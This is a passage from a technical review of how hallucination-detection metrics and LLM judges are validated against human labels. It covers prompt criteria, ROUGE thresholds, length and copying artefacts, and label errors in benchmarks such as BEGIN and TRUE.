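With the strict threshold, the entailment model flagged 94% of the correct answers. Its kappa was 0.053 on Llama's answers, 0.025 on Gemma's and 0.049 on Mistral's, hardly better than it would get by flagging every answer. The best threshold was 0.01, the lowest nonzero value the researchers tried, which suggests that the model almost never rated a correct answer as likely to follow from its reference.

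The researchers attribute this to the criterion, since entailment cannot distinguish a true addition from a false one. That is surely part of the explanation, but the test also gave the entailment model only the reference and the answer, without the question. "Melbourne" does not entail "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne", even though that sentence adds nothing beyond the question and the reference. Q² avoids this problem by attaching the question to both answers before comparing them. An entailment model that was also given the question might do a good deal better on these answers, so the result is weak evidence against entailment models in general.

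### Changing the criterion in a judge's prompt

In the study's main experiment, seven LLM judges evaluated the same answers under different instructions. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination is any claim that contradicts the reference answer or is not supported by it, and judges may not use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, only contradictions and false specific details count as hallucinations, and correct information that is missing from the reference does not. This prompt also breaks the decision into a series of yes-or-no questions.

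The switch raised GPT-5.4's kappa on Llama's answers from 0.306 to 0.779, but raised Claude Opus 4.7's only from 0.712 to 0.764. The next table gives kappa for all seven judges, again averaged over the three sets of answers. The arrows run from the faithfulness prompt to the factual-correctness prompt.

| Judge | Kappa | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
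| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers, and its kappa was 0.021. It arguably followed its instructions better than Claude Opus 4.7, which passed most true additions even though the prompt told it not to. A judge that follows a prompt loosely can agree better with people when the prompt sets the wrong criterion. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that a more capable judge does not automatically apply the intended criterion, and the results for these two models are good evidence for that.

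Every judge missed more hallucinations with the factual-correctness prompt, so some of the change is leniency. The trade-off was clearly worthwhile for GPT-5.4, whose balanced accuracy, calculated from the error counts, rose from 0.61 to 0.87. Llama-3-8B's balanced accuracy was 0.65 under both prompts, so it became more lenient without getting better at telling the two kinds of answer apart. All seven judges had passed a check with six simple cases, one of them a correct answer with a true addition. Understanding the rule in an easy case was evidently not enough for the smallest models to apply it to real answers.

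A longer version of the factual-correctness prompt, with extra rules for unusual cases, brought no consistent improvement.

This prompt should also agree better with the human labels because the researchers wrote it from the rules that the annotators followed. If the annotators had labelled for faithfulness, the faithfulness prompt might well have done better. The experiment measures how much agreement falls when the prompt doesn't match the annotators' rules, and for some judges the drop is very large. The TruthfulQA prompt of Kulkarni and colleagues has a similar mismatch.

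### Prompt structure and extra detail

The two prompts differ in format as well as criterion, since only the factual-correctness prompt has a decision tree. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote a structured version of the faithfulness prompt and a terse version of the factual-correctness one, and ran GPT-5-mini with all four on the 900 answers. The kappas were:

| Criterion | Terse prompt | Structured prompt |
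|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.305 with the terse format and by 0.434 with the structured one. Adding structure raised kappa by 0.025 under factual correctness, with a confidence interval that reached zero, and lowered it by 0.104 under faithfulness, so the format does not explain the improvement.

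The control doesn't separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of allowing outside knowledge. Both faithfulness prompts forbid outside knowledge and both factual-correctness prompts allow it, so the gain could come from a better definition, from letting the model use what it knows, or from both. Separating the two completely may be impossible, because no one can confirm that an added claim is true using only a reference that doesn't mention it.

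In another experiment, the researchers kept the faithfulness prompt but shortened the answers. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, reduce each one to the part that answers the question by deleting words, without adding or rewriting any. People who could not see the judge's labels checked the shortened answers and rejected two. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

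GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Its verdict changed from "hallucinated" to "not hallucinated" on 45 answers and in the other direction on 4. One of the 45 was the answer to the Yarra question. The full version added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, and GPT-5-mini did not flag the shortened version, which left that detail out.

This is direct evidence that extra detail causes many of the false positives, but not all, since 28 answers stayed flagged after it was removed. That conclusion assumes the extra detail is true. Valjakka and colleagues describe the removed text in ten sample answers as generic elaboration, but one of those answers states that the Greeks and Romans coloured statues with a technique called "flesh-toning". If this specific claim is false, the answer should have counted as a hallucination under the study's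 rule. The researchers did not record how often annotators looked things up, so we can't tell whether anyone checked it.

### Judges compared with a second annotator

Even the best judges had a lower average kappa than the 0.808 between the two annotators, and Valjakka and colleagues describe the automatic methods as substantially worse than a second human annotator. Long answers account for nearly all of the gap between the best judges and the annotators.

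The models had a limit of 96 or 128 tokens per answer, and 258 of the 900 answers were cut off at this limit. Most of these were for TruthfulQA questions. The table separates the cut-off answers from the complete ones and gives kappa with the first annotator, using the factual-correctness prompt for the judges.

| Labeller | Complete answers | Cut-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.80 | 0.53 |
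| GPT-5.4 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Second annotator | 0.83 | 0.75 |

On complete answers, the three judges agreed with the first annotator about as often as the second annotator did. Cutting answers off is probably not the main problem, because agreement also fell with length among complete answers. The judges disagreed with the first annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer contains more claims, and a single false one makes the whole answer a hallucination. The judges had no search engine, so they had to rely on memory to check an obscure date or name deep in an answer, whereas the annotators could look it up.

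The commercial judges also agreed with one another, with kappas from 0.72 to 0.88 under the factual-correctness criterion. These tend to be higher than their agreement with the annotator. The judges may share the same mistakes, or they may be right where the annotator was wrong. The study can't show which, because its human labels come from one person, who labeled 600 of the answers.

### ROUGE and an LLM judge on 200 answers

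For *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues ran an earlier human study of Mistral-7B's answers to questions that people had typed into Google (the NQ-Open dataset). Three volunteers, recruited among friends and acquaintances, each marked 200 answers as correct, incorrect or a refusal, with a reported kappa of 0.799. The researchers compared the volunteers' consensus with labels from ROUGE-L, at the usual threshold of 0.3, and from GPT-4o-mini as a judge. One example in the judge's prompt marks a correct answer with true additions as correct, so the prompt already discourages the strict reading that hurt GPT-5.4's performance.

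| Method | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Correct answers flagged (of 130) | Hallucinations missed (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 | 24 | 3 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 | 100 | 3 |

The paper does not define "agreement" or publish the last two columns. The counts shown here match every published figure if people labelled 70 of the 200 answers as hallucinated and "agreement" means Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement would then be 86.5% for the judge and 48.5% for ROUGE-L.

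The paper is inconsistent about ROUGE's errors. The preprint's discussion of the human study describes ROUGE as having high precision but missing many hallucinations. The preprint's table shows the reverse, as do its abstract and the abstract of the version published at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. The table and abstracts are surely right, because a recall of 0.957 means that ROUGE missed only about 4% of the hallucinations.

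According to the main text of *The Illusion of Progress*, the researchers included a balanced share of cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The appendix describes the whole sample as a collection of such disagreements. The two methods can't have disagreed on all 200 answers, because then exactly one of them would have flagged each hallucination and their recalls would add up to 1. Both recalls are 0.957. The counts imply that the methods disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the answers.

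When two methods disagree on a yes-or-no label, one must be wrong, so a sample with extra disagreements makes at least one method look worse than it would on ordinary answers. This probably affected ROUGE most, so 0.142 is not a reliable estimate of its typical agreement with people. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable, because the counts imply that people agreed with the judge in at least 79% of the disagreements, whatever their exact number.

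### The ROUGE threshold

ROUGE-L made opposite errors in the two studies. It missed about half of the hallucinations in the 900 answers of Valjakka and colleagues. In the smaller study, it missed only 3 of 70 but wrongly flagged most of the correct answers. The difference comes largely from the threshold. The best thresholds for the 900 answers were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the conventional 0.3. A correct full-sentence answer scores low against a short reference, as the Austen answer did, so a high threshold can flag it as a hallucination.

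ROUGE-L ranks answers reasonably well. Janiak and colleagues compared its scores, without any threshold, with their judge's labels on thousands of answers and found an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.825 for Mistral-7B. When the models answered without worked examples, ROUGE-L did better than BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval. A fixed cut-off of 0.3 discards much of this information. Tuning the cut-off helps, but ROUGE-L still reached a kappa of only about 0.40 on the 900 answers, well below that of a good judge.

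### Detectors rescored with the judge's labels

Because so many researchers label their test answers with ROUGE, *The Illusion of Progress* also tests how changing the labels affects the scores of published hallucination detectors. The researchers ran six detectors on answers to NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD questions and scored each one against ROUGE's labels and then against the judge's.

Besides semantic entropy and perplexity, they tested length-normalised entropy, which averages the model's uncertainty over tokens so that answers don't score as more uncertain just because they are long. The other three metrics use the model's internal activity. EigenScore measures how much it varies between several answers to one question, while eRank and LogDet measure how spread out it is within one answer. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three datasets.

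| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

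All six detectors scored lower on Mistral's answers when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE's. On Llama's answers, three scored lower and three scored higher, so the paper's conclusion that every method drops steeply is too strong. eRank ranked first on Llama and EigenScore on Mistral under ROUGE's labels, but semantic entropy ranked first on both under the judge's.

The largest drop was in perplexity's score on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the new score. Relative to the old score, the drop is 31%. Perplexity's lead over guessing, which scores 0.50, is more informative than either percentage, and it shrank from 0.352 to 0.084.

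The two sets of labels differ greatly on those answers, with ROUGE counting 7.8% as correct and the judge 39.0%. ROUGE tends to reject long answers whether or not they are right, and several of the detectors also respond to length, which would have raised their scores under ROUGE's labels. With five short worked examples in the prompt, Mistral's answers were closer in form to the references and the gap between the labels narrowed, with ROUGE counting 20.9% as correct and the judge 35.8%. EigenScore's average fall on Mistral shrank from 0.161 to 0.066.

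The new scores are based on the judge's labels rather than human labels, and in the human study about a quarter of the answers that the judge flagged were correct. None of the published AUROC figures is below 0.50, although several detectors are so close to chance that some should have scored slightly below it. The researchers may have set each detector's direction after seeing the labels, in which case a high score from the same detector could indicate a hallucination under ROUGE but a correct answer under the judge. The PR-AUC figures also look unusable. ROUGE labels 92.2% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as hallucinated, so no detector could score below about 0.78, yet the paper reports 0.664 for perplexity.

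### Smaller validations from 2026

Many papers now include a short check of the judge that produced their labels. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained hallucination detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini. They tested this judge on 2,000 TruthfulQA answers that humans had already labeled correct or incorrect, and it matched the human labels 95.3% of the time (kappa 0.91). Of its 87 errors, 83 were correct answers that it marked as wrong. The researchers attribute these mostly to answers that were right but hedged or incomplete.

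The 95.3% agreement covers only 1,853 of the 2,000 answers. The judge rechecks every answer it has flagged, this time using its own knowledge, and the researchers discard the answer if the verdict changes. This removed 147 answers. Across all 2,000, the judge's first verdicts matched the human labels between 88.3% of the time, if all the discarded answers were correct, and 95.7%, if all were incorrect. The lower end seems more likely because the remaining errors are so one-sided.

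Valjakka and colleagues used the same model as a judge on TruthfulQA questions, and with the factual-correctness prompt its kappa was between 0.48 and 0.66, depending on which model had written the answers. The gap from 0.91 is large, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and the mix of correct and incorrect answers differ. TruthfulQA's ready-made answers are mostly a single sentence, while the models' answers to the same kind of question usually reached the token limit. A high score on the dataset's own answers is weak evidence of how well the judge will do on the answers researchers want to label.

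Dialogue has had less attention. *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that offer emotional support and can look up facts such as the weather or nearby places. An LLM judge decided whether each factual detail in a reply came from the user or from a look-up. This tests faithfulness but ignores common-sense remarks and general advice. When people checked 150 replies, the judge's precision was 0.895 and its kappa was 0.699. The researchers take this as confirmation that the judge is reliable.

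The published statistics are consistent with a sample in which people found 67 hallucinated replies and the judge caught 51 of them, with 6 false alarms. The judge therefore missed about a quarter of the hallucinations, and precision does not count these misses. Three annotators each labelled a different set of 50 replies, so there is no measure of how well people agree with one another. The annotators also worked from the judge's prompt, which makes the comparison fair to the judge. But if the prompt defines hallucination badly, the annotators and the judge will make the same mistake and still agree.

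### New labels compared with reused ones

Comparing prompts would have been hard with BEGIN or HaluEval, because a judge that applies a different criterion from the dataset's gets a low score that doesn't show why. Researchers who collect new labels can also have two people label the same answers, then compare the judge's kappa with the kappa between the two people. The best judges do quite well in this comparison on short, complete answers.

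Each kappa for one model's answers is statistically imprecise because it is based on only 300 answers. At that sample size, raw agreement of about 89% has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 made 33 errors on Llama's answers and Claude Opus 4.7 made 35, too small a difference to favour either. Kappa also varies between runs. On the same Llama answers, with the same prompt, GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.756 in one run and 0.811 in another. A benchmark with thousands of labelled responses is better for ranking metrics that perform similarly, provided that its labels fit the purpose.

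Both of the larger studies collected new labels, but for answers from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than a leading model's. Both also used questions with short reference answers, so they don't show how the same judges would do on a conversation with a long knowledge source, where the metrics tested on BEGIN had the most trouble. For question answering, a useful next step would be to have people relabel the same 900 answers for faithfulness. If GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt then agreed closely with them, its kappa of 0.021 on Mistral's answers would be due almost entirely to the instructions.

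## Tests of whether metrics respond to wording and length

A metric can agree with human labels without checking any facts if the hallucinated responses in a dataset share an easily measured feature, such as being longer or copying less of the source. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) imagine a test set in which every reply is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would agree closely with human quality ratings on that set but would be little use on ordinary replies.

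Under their definition, a metric is spuriously correlated with a surface feature if it agrees with human judgments on the usual evaluation data, but stops agreeing with them and still follows the feature on a test set where the feature doesn't predict those judgments. A single agreement score therefore can't reveal the problem. Researchers have to break the link between the feature and the human label, either by sorting existing responses or by editing them.

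### Copying from the source in dialogue

Replies that copy their source are usually faithful to it, so even a good metric will correlate somewhat with copying. Durmus and colleagues measured copying in Wizard of Wikipedia replies by *coverage*, the share of a reply's words that appear in the source, and by *density*, which reflects the length of the copied runs of words. Both correlated better with human judgments of support than two trained metrics did. One of those metrics, an entailment model built for dialogue, correlated at 0.37 with the human judgments and 0.51 with density. A metric that tracked support should correlate more strongly with the human judgments than with density.

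In the 2022 BEGIN study, Dziri and colleagues sorted responses into three groups by density. On every overlap and similarity metric, and on Q², unsupported responses that copied heavily scored higher on average than supported responses that paraphrased. The Velling Bridge example shows the same pattern, since the reply with the wrong year scores higher on word overlap than the faithful paraphrase. Of these metrics, only Q² still clearly separated supported from unsupported responses within the low-copying group.

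Dziri and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict BEGIN's three categories, and none got above 46% on macro F1, the plain average of the three classes' F1 scores. Random guessing would get about 33% at best. The researchers trained the best classifier on 8,000 examples they generated for this purpose. T5 got 35% after training on a standard entailment dataset and 26% after training on a dialogue entailment dataset.

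Those two low scores partly result from how the researchers translated the labels. They treated "contradiction" as unattributable and "neutral" as generic. A claim that the source never mentions is neutral in entailment terms, so a classifier that correctly labelled it neutral would still be marked wrong on BEGIN. The classifiers also recognised supported responses much better when those responses copied the source, and they usually did worse on unsupported responses that copied it. The translation doesn't explain this effect.

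Source length also affects scores. In all three categories, metrics gave higher scores to responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, the corpus with the shortest sources. Word-overlap scores depend on source length because recall falls with every source word that the reply leaves out. A 20-word reply copied exactly from its source has a Knowledge-F1 of 0.85 if the source has 27 words, the Wizard of Wikipedia average, and 0.14 if it has 271, the TopicalChat average. A threshold that suits one corpus will therefore fail on another. The evidence that source length affects other kinds of metrics is weaker, since the three corpora also differ in topic and style.

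Durmus and colleagues tried to train a metric to judge faithfulness without depending on copying. During training, they penalised it when a second model could predict density, a measure of copying, from its internal representations. They then tested whether the metric could identify which of two news summarisation systems people had rated as more faithful. Among systems that were faithful but copied little, it was right 59% of the time, against 38% for the better of two existing metrics. This is a large improvement, but only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

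### Copying and split documents in newer evaluators

Godbole and Jia repeated this kind of analysis on GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models. They grouped human-labelled claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appear in the document. In summarisation and long-form question answering, the models caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the groups with the most overlap. All five also tended to reject supported claims that shared little wording with the document.

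Sorting claims by their overlap with the source can't fully establish why a metric makes errors. An unsupported claim that copies nearly all of its wording from the source contains only a small error, such as one wrong date, which any reader would find hard to spot. The rejected paraphrases are better evidence that a metric relies on wording, although a heavy paraphrase can also require more inference. Godbole and Jia advise anyone validating an evaluator to sample claims from every level of overlap, which would at least expose both kinds of error.

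They tested document splitting more directly by running Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the same claims with whole documents and with 500-token chunks. On documents of more than 500 words, splitting made the model accept claims about 6% less often. The model rejected more supported claims but also caught more unsupported ones. To find the claims most at risk, the researchers compared each claim's overlap with the whole document and with its best-matching chunk. Where the chunk overlapped less than the whole document did, more than 10% of verdicts switched to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets, while fewer than 5% switched the other way. Because the model and the claims stayed the same, this is good evidence that splitting itself causes false alarms.

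Researchers can also control for wording by editing the text. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to the ends of summaries. Scores from most of the trained metrics, including UniEval and MiniCheck, rose by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as they did when people corrected the factual errors. In one example, which the researchers chose because the effect was large, an added phrase raised MiniCheck's score for an unsupported claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold for accepting a claim. The study used summaries, but researchers apply the same metrics to dialogue and question answering.

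### Answer length and ROUGE labels

In question answering, length causes the most trouble. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that the scores of several hallucination detectors correlate strongly with answer length. For EigenScore, the correlation was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. For semantic entropy, it was 0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral.

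If wrong answers are longer, any useful detector will correlate somewhat with length, but not this strongly. On Mistral's answers, with worked examples in the prompt, EigenScore and length each had an AUROC of about 0.69 against the judge's labels. If they were related only because both predict errors, their correlation would be roughly 0.1, assuming normally distributed scores and balanced classes. Perplexity is harder to interpret because its correlation with length was 0.84 on Llama and −0.42 on Mistral.

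The paper also used length alone as a detector. The table gives AUROC averaged over three question sets. "Mean length" is the average length of several sampled answers to the same question.

| Answers | Semantic entropy, judge labels | Length, judge labels | Mean length, judge labels | Semantic entropy, ROUGE labels | Length, ROUGE labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with worked examples | 0.773 | 0.671 | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.692 |
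| Mistral, with worked examples | 0.732 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.750 | 0.865 |
| Llama, without examples | 0.760 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.751 | 0.790 |
| Mistral, without examples | 0.712 | 0.644 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.908 |

According to the paper, simple length measures "rival or exceed" detectors like semantic entropy. With the judge's labels, length predicts wrong answers moderately well, coming close to semantic entropy but not exceeding it in any of these averages. Length is an excellent predictor of which answers ROUGE labels wrong. With ROUGE's labels, it beats semantic entropy in three of the four rows, and on answers generated without worked examples it beats every other detector in the study.

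If an answer of *n* words contains all *m* words of the reference in order, its ROUGE-L score is 2m/(m + n). This falls below 0.3, the cutoff for a hallucination, once the answer is more than 5.7 times as long as the reference. When the reference is a single word, every answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

### The repetition experiment

To isolate this effect, the researchers took Mistral's answers and repeated their sentences once, twice or four times. The number of repetitions changed, and the facts in the answers did not. Detection AUROC rose anyway:

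| Repetitions | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| One | 0.935 | 0.894 | 0.901 |
| Two | 0.955 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| Four | 0.964 | 0.948 | 0.919 |

The numbers measure how well a detector predicts labels derived from ROUGE, although the paper's caption describes the test as manipulating ROUGE scores. ROUGE scores themselves usually fall when an answer repeats itself. For example, "It was published in 1813" scores 0.33 against the reference "1813" and is not labeled a hallucination. When the sentence is written twice, the score drops to 0.18 and the answer is labeled a hallucination.

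After four repetitions, a one-sentence answer that contains the whole reference passes only if the original answer was at most 13% longer than the reference. If the researchers repeated every answer, the labels at that point reflected little more than whether the model's original answer was as short as the dataset's. A detector whose scores track answer length would predict such labels very well.

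The experiment therefore shows that AUROC against ROUGE labels can rise greatly without any improvement in detecting false statements. It doesn't measure how much length inflated any particular published result. The table also omits the detector's name, although the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity. Repeating the test with the judge's labels would show whether the detector's ability to find wrong answers had changed.

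### Benchmarks whose wrong answers look different

*The Illusion of Progress* also found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval were longer than correct ones, and took this as a sign of a fundamental link between length and hallucination. HaluEval can't support that conclusion, because ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers but not the correct ones, and the difference in length may just reflect who wrote them.

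In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect hallucinations without the question or the source, using only six features of the answer: word count, average word length, vocabulary variety, hedging rate, number of negations, and whether it opens with a negation. On HaluEval's questions, where hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.973. The best PR-AUC that Kulkarni and colleagues reported on HaluEval questions was 0.93. The two measures differ, but random guessing scores 0.50 on both here. Because the classifier scored this well without checking facts, a high score on this set is very weak evidence that a metric checks them.

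The problem carries over when developers reuse data. HaluBench, a later benchmark, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval's questions. Other datasets have similar length gaps. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that in 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones averaged 35.0.

On TruthfulQA, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%, mostly through negation. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this cue is partly legitimate, because the right answer to a question about a misconception is often "no", but they recommend removing the pairs that most reinforce the pattern. Doing so cut the set from 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the AUROC to 0.528. Surface features can't explain every good result on TruthfulQA, because the judge that Fujikawa and Sato tested on its ready-made answers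 matched the human labels far more than 68.9% of the time.

### Telling a real signal from an artefact

Length can be evidence of error, since a longer response makes more claims that could be wrong. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of being wrong, 23% of responses with five claims would contain at least one error, compared with 64% of responses with twenty claims.

Human annotators also find hallucinations more often in longer responses. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used RAGTruth, a set of responses in which annotators marked every passage that the source did not support. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The number of tokens alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty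 measures in the study.

But length can't tell which of two equally long responses is wrong. To find out whether a metric can, researchers compare responses of similar length and see whether its scores still separate the good from the bad. Agnimo and colleagues did this within each fifth. The probability that the model gave to the whole response, which falls with every added token, kept an AUROC of at least 0.64 in all five groups for Mistral. For both Llama models it fell to around chance or below. The same metric therefore carried information beyond length for one model and almost none for the others. (Length itself scored only 0.54 to 0.57 on average within the groups, which is to be expected when little variation in length remains.)

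Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, matched faithful and hallucinated answers by word count before testing. This reduced the AUROC of length to between 0.50 and 0.53, but perplexity still scored 0.81 to 0.91, so it was clearly measuring more than length. A different artefact may have raised perplexity's score. The hallucinated answers contained changes requested in a prompt, and a model may assign such changes low probability simply because it would not have generated them itself. On 875 human-labelled RAGTruth answers, perplexity averaged only 0.58.

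The reverse comparison holds correctness fixed and tests whether the score still correlates with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) applies it to a detector based on the model's confidence in the first token of its answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, holding correctness fixed shrank the detector's correlation with length from −0.16 to −0.02 for Llama's answers, so nearly all of the correlation came from wrong answers being longer. For Mistral's answers on TriviaQA, the correlation shrank only from −0.25 to −0.17, so some dependence on length itself remained.

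### Tests on LLM judges

Among the metrics that Ramprasad and Wallace tested, a GPT-4o-mini judge was the most robust. Adding empty phrases barely changed its scores, and it consistently scored corrected summaries higher than the originals. Its weakness was that it relied on its own knowledge. When the researchers altered documents to state something false, the judge rated a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered documents. The effect is small, but a faithfulness judge should not favour true claims that the document contradicts.

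Newer tests pair edits that should change a verdict with edits that shouldn't. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites a response so that its correct label flips, and also produces paraphrased, longer and shorter versions that should keep the original score. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes edits that corrupt numbers and edits that append repeated sentences. In the bridge reply, changing 1932 to 1952 should change a hallucination judge's verdict, but repeating the sentence should not. The earlier test by Valjakka and colleagues removed extra detail from correct answers. This changed length and content together, so the test can't show which change affected the judge's verdict.

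Direct evidence on length is mixed. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), an LLM judge's errors correlated only weakly with text length (0.17). Its AUROC was 0.89 on the shortest quarter of texts, 0.97 on the third quarter and 0.90 on the longest, so it did not fall steadily with length. AUROC dropped to 0.80 on the longest tenth, but that group had only 31 texts.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that models checking medical answers caught errors less often when the answers were longer. Detection rates also varied with the model that wrote the answer, and differences in length accounted for about two fifths of that variation. The checkers may be biased toward long answers, but an error is also harder to find among more claims. Adding true, relevant sentences around the same error would test whether the extra claims make it harder to find, and repeating sentences already in the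 answer would test for a bias toward length alone.

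## Studies that re-examine the human labels

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the human labels as correct, although a spot check in *TRUE* found mistakes among them. Since 2024, several research groups have had people recheck published labels. They usually start with labels that differ from language models' judgments, because rechecking a whole dataset would take too long.

### How wrong labels change a score

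Suppose 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, at random. A perfect metric then agrees with only 90% of them. A metric that is right 95% of the time agrees with a label when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since there are only two possible labels:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The true gap between the two metrics is 5 points, but the measured gap is 4. Random errors lower the scores of good metrics and narrow the gaps between them, but on average they do not change the ranking.

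Label errors lower balanced accuracy and kappa more when one class dominates. If 830 of 1,000 responses are really hallucinated and 10% of the labels in each class are flipped, the "not hallucinated" group contains 153 correct labels and 83 wrong ones. A perfect metric would then have a balanced accuracy of 0.81 and a kappa of 0.69 against these labels.

Errors that the metric and the annotators share have the opposite effect. If *m* is the metric's error rate, *e* is the share of wrong labels, and *s* is the share of responses on which both are wrong, then

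agreement = 1 − m − e + 2s

In the example above, *m* is 0.05 and *e* is 0.10. If the errors are independent, they coincide on 0.5% of responses and agreement is again 0.86. If all the metric's errors fall on responses that the annotators also got wrong, *s* is 0.05 and agreement is 0.95, higher than the perfect metric's 0.90. A flawed metric scores higher than a perfect one whenever more than half of its errors coincide with wrong labels. This is most likely when the metric and the annotators miss the same small details, or when the metric was trained on labels with the same faults.

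### Label errors in four *TRUE* datasets

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked 160 examples from each of four datasets in the *TRUE* collection, one dataset per task. GPT-4 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, scored every example under four prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. When the combined verdict differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing the original label or the models' verdict. They then discussed the examples they disagreed on.

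| Dataset | Texts | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (early release) | Chatbot replies | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The last column shows the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. In one BEGIN example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The experts corrected the dataset's label of "inconsistent" for this reply.

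These percentages imply that the experts overturned about 84 of 182 disputed labels, so the models were wrong slightly more often than the original annotators. However, when the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.93 and its accuracy from 73% to 83%. But DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on other examples from the same datasets, dropped from 0.84 to 0.80 AUROC and from second to eighth among nine models. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned the datasets' errors, which would have raised its score against the old labels. Of the examples with wrong labels, 58% were consistent with their source, but DeBERTa-v3 called only 36% consistent.

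The method partly explains the size of GPT-4's gain. Labels could change only where they differed from the models' combined verdict, so every correction moved a label toward that verdict. The gain is still informative, because the experts had to reach the models' answer without seeing it, and models that took no part in the flagging also improved. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 0.81 to 0.91. But nobody rechecked the other 458 labels, so any error that the annotators and the models shared still counts as correct.

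### Adjudicators who saw the models' reasons

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a less blind procedure. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the news summaries in two datasets from *TRUE*: QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted the first unsupported phrase it found. Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 QAGS-C summaries on which the models and the label did not all agree, and 100 of the 242 such summaries in SummEval.

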